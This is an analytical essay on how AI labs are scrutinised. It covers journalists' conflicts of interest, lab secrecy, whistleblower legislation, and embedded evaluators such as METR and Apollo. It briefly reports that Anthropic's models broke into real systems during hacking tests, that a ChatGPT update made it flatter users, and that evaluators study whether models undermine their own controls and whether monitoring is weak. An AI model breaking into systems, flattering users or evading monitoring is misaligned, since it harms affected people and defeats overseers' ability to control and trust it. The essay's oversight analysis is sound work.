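Several outlets that investigate OpenAI also license their articles to it. The Financial Times, News Corp (which owns The Wall Street Journal) and Vox Media announced licensing deals with the company in the spring of 2024, and The Washington Post followed in April 2025. The Journal reported that News Corp's deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, which would pay many reporters' salaries.

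The New York Times, which has published some of the most damaging accounts of OpenAI, stands to gain if the company loses in court. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used its articles without permission to train their models. The Times also takes money from Amazon, which licensed its articles in May 2025 and is a major investor in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The Times mentions the lawsuit in its articles about OpenAI, but readers cannot tell from the disclosure whether the conflict affected its coverage.

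There is no good evidence that any of this has affected coverage, and some individual stories suggest it has not. Vox Media announced its deal twelve days after Kelsey Piper's first story about OpenAI's exit agreements, by which time her reporting had already forced OpenAI to back down. The Financial Times reported on OpenAI's shortened safety tests about a year after signing its deal. The Journal broke the Tumbler Ridge story nearly two years after News Corp signed.

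Readers can't tell from published stories whether an editor dropped others. Gurun and Butler found that local newspapers favour local advertisers, which is a reason to suspect that licensing money could slant coverage too. Publishers signed with AI companies at different times, so economists could compare how coverage changed at outlets after they signed with how it changed at outlets that had not signed, much as Heese and colleagues did with newspaper closures. But with a few dozen publishers and a handful of investigations a year, they would detect only a large effect.

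A better test of the Times's reporting is whether reporters at outlets that aren't suing OpenAI found the same things. Reuters heard similar complaints about OpenAI's weak security from five people. No such outlet has yet supported the claim that executives dismissed two employees' emails about monitoring, although OpenAI's own report confirmed that the monitoring was poor.

Reporters also need executives to talk to them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed some OpenAI staff with the company's approval, which made their account of the update that made ChatGPT flatter users more complete. A journalist who depends on the next such interview has a reason to soften criticism of the company. Parloff's admiring 2014 cover story helped make Theranos famous, while Carreyrou relied on former employees and documents to expose the company.

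Charities pay for some AI reporting as well. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places fellows in newsrooms, and its funders have included Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which spends heavily on reducing the dangers of advanced AI. Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. An AI company can fairly complain that such grants lead to more stories about danger even if no funder ever sees a draft, because the grants help determine which reporters spend a year on the subject. This complaint is about the choice of subject, so it is weaker against a particular story that rests on a document, which readers can judge whoever paid the reporter.

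### The case for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why the company can't publish everything that bears on safety. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An article listing the kinds of behaviour a lab's monitoring misses could help a hacker misuse the model unnoticed. The same details might help a competitor build a better monitor, which would be harmless or even good, but leaked training methods could help it build a more powerful model sooner.

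Secrets can leak even through people a company has vetted. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, someone who had noticed a misconfiguration during a security review later used it to access data at the bank Capital One. The paper recommends that labs log which files a reviewer opens, keep sensitive papers in a reading room and split up reviewers' duties. None of these controls covers a reporter's source or the reporter's laptop. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

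The labs also worry that people who expect a leak will write less down. An engineer who leaves her doubts out of an email to keep them out of a newspaper also keeps them from the manager who might have acted on them. Homewood and colleagues list employee self-censorship as a similar risk of outside reviews. But they also cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had not reported to senior management. How AI lab staff respond to leaks is unknown, and the companies have published no evidence on it.

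A safety failure can usually be described without the dangerous details. The stories about AI labs that had the most effect concerned a contract, a set of rules for chatbots and a decision not to call the police, and none of them needed to disclose a training method. METR's published reviews also support this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might go rogue. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

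The reply fails when the danger is itself the secret. In November 2026 METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speedup is a danger because a company whose models improve very fast may outrun its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, one of its main measurements fell from 1.9 to 1.4.

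In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A British parliamentary committee asked for the redacted passages. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, but conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

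The refusal is defensible, because an AI company that believes the race is moving too fast has a reason not to help its competitors speed up. But the refusal also leaves legislators unable to check evidence about a danger that Anthropic itself calls serious. A confidential briefing might have addressed both concerns, but White did not offer one in the letter.

### Lobbying over whistleblower bills

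OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have used the same argument in politics. They lobbied against laws that contained whistleblower protections, saying the protections could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. However, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which has a whistleblower section, in September 2025. When AIWI campaigned that year for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company, which The Information does not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

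LawAI observes that protecting whistleblowers has been less controversial than most AI legislation, even among people who generally oppose regulating the industry. The dispute is mostly about scope. LawAI thinks that SB 53's sponsors wrote it to minimise controversy, and says an early draft would probably not have protected an employee who reported that, in tests, a model gave excellent advice on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The draft's list of threats did not include conventional explosives, and neither does the final list. Legislators did lower the number of deaths or serious injuries that a danger must threaten, from more than 100 to more than 50.

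One compromise is a government office or hotline that can handle secrets safely. LawAI suggests the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, if it already collects sensitive information from AI developers, and cites railway and trucking laws under which agencies set up similar reporting channels. Another compromise is to make NDAs unenforceable against reports to that office while leaving them otherwise in force. Both measures would address the fear that an employee will carry secrets to a rival, but they would inform the public only if the office published what it learned.

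### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a different way to inform the public by committing the company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The report's term for these evaluators is embedded assessors.

Access inside a lab matters because many failures happen long before a model is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether a company's monitoring covers everywhere it uses a model, or how its staff respond to an alarm.

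Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six people from METR have company equipment and office space. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's publications. METR may tell readers when material has been redacted and whether a conclusion depended on it. For the study of research speed, METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal figures over eleven weeks. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

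On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site examining whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Apollo has six people on site for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

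NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the terms of OpenAI's pilots much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to hold them, but noted that its announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. By 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's project, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale, the group that found the German wiki, thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. Apollo could discuss the problem because it had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly.

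### What METR could see

METR's review of 20 October 2026 shows how much difference private evidence can make, even when reviewers are not based inside the company. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue aims their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. METR did the review under older terms that let Anthropic veto it, but Anthropic did not veto it or redact anything.

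METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without METR, readers could not have guessed that these examples were unfavourable, but they did not learn what had happened in them. They have to trust METR's judgement, much as newspaper readers have to trust a reporter who has seen a document but not printed it.

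The public and private versions of the report also differed on how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording is literally true of 1.97, but it would lead most people to imagine a lower figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

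METR can sometimes judge whether a company's secrecy is reasonable. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the passages cut from the public version and assessed whether the cuts were justified. A reporter who asks a company why it cut a passage can't check the answer against the missing text.

Outside scrutiny can also uncover failures that a company has missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity during hacking tests and announced that the models had broken into three real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had its model Claude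 examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Journalists could not have run these searches themselves, or learned of the fourth break-in from a leak before someone at Anthropic knew about it.

### Whether an assessor is independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, since METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, unlike a bank supervisor, whose authority comes from law. METR also acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some lab staff. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

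Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority. If METR found a dangerous fault, it could publish, within the limits on redaction, and hope somebody acted. The charge of dependence is harder to judge. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million, so it does not need Anthropic's money, and it has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once. But it needs Anthropic's permission to stay, much as a reporter who relies on interviews, rather than on a leaked document, needs executives to keep answering questions.

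Employees may not find an assessor easier to approach than a reporter. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had been its technical contact for METR. A company that arranges the interviews also knows whom the assessor spoke to. A reporter can promise to keep a source's name secret, and most American states have shield laws that help reporters keep that promise.

| | Reporter | Embedded assessor |
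|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the subject | The newsroom | The assessor and the company, by agreement |
| Model behaviour in internal tests | Only what an insider or an affected outsider reveals | Can search the records directly |
| What managers knew and why they acted | Often the main subject | Only if it falls within the agreed scope |
| Sources | Can stay unknown to the company | The company may know whom the assessor interviewed |
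| Company's power over the text | Can respond, threaten or sue | Can redact, and at OpenAI ask for a delay |
| What readers can check | Any document or named source in the story | The published evidence, and whether the assessor says something is missing |

Neither Apollo's nor Transluce's project would have covered OpenAI's exit agreements or its decision about the Tumbler Ridge account, because those involved lawyers and managers and had little to do with how a model behaves in training. An assessor who noticed something like this by chance might have no right to publish it. But a reporter with a dozen sources at Anthropic could not have calculated the 1.97 figure or found the fourth break-in.

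Reporters can also investigate the assessments. NPR compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's promise, and a newspaper could find out whether a lab changed an assessor's access after an unwelcome finding. METR's report on Anthropic's research helps reporters know what to ask about, because it includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. To obtain the redacted evidence, a reporter would need an Anthropic employee willing to break an NDA over information that could help competitors build more powerful models sooner. The argument for publishing all of it would be weaker than for any previous leak from an AI lab. Publishing a single sentence on whether the evidence supports METR's estimate would be much easier to defend.
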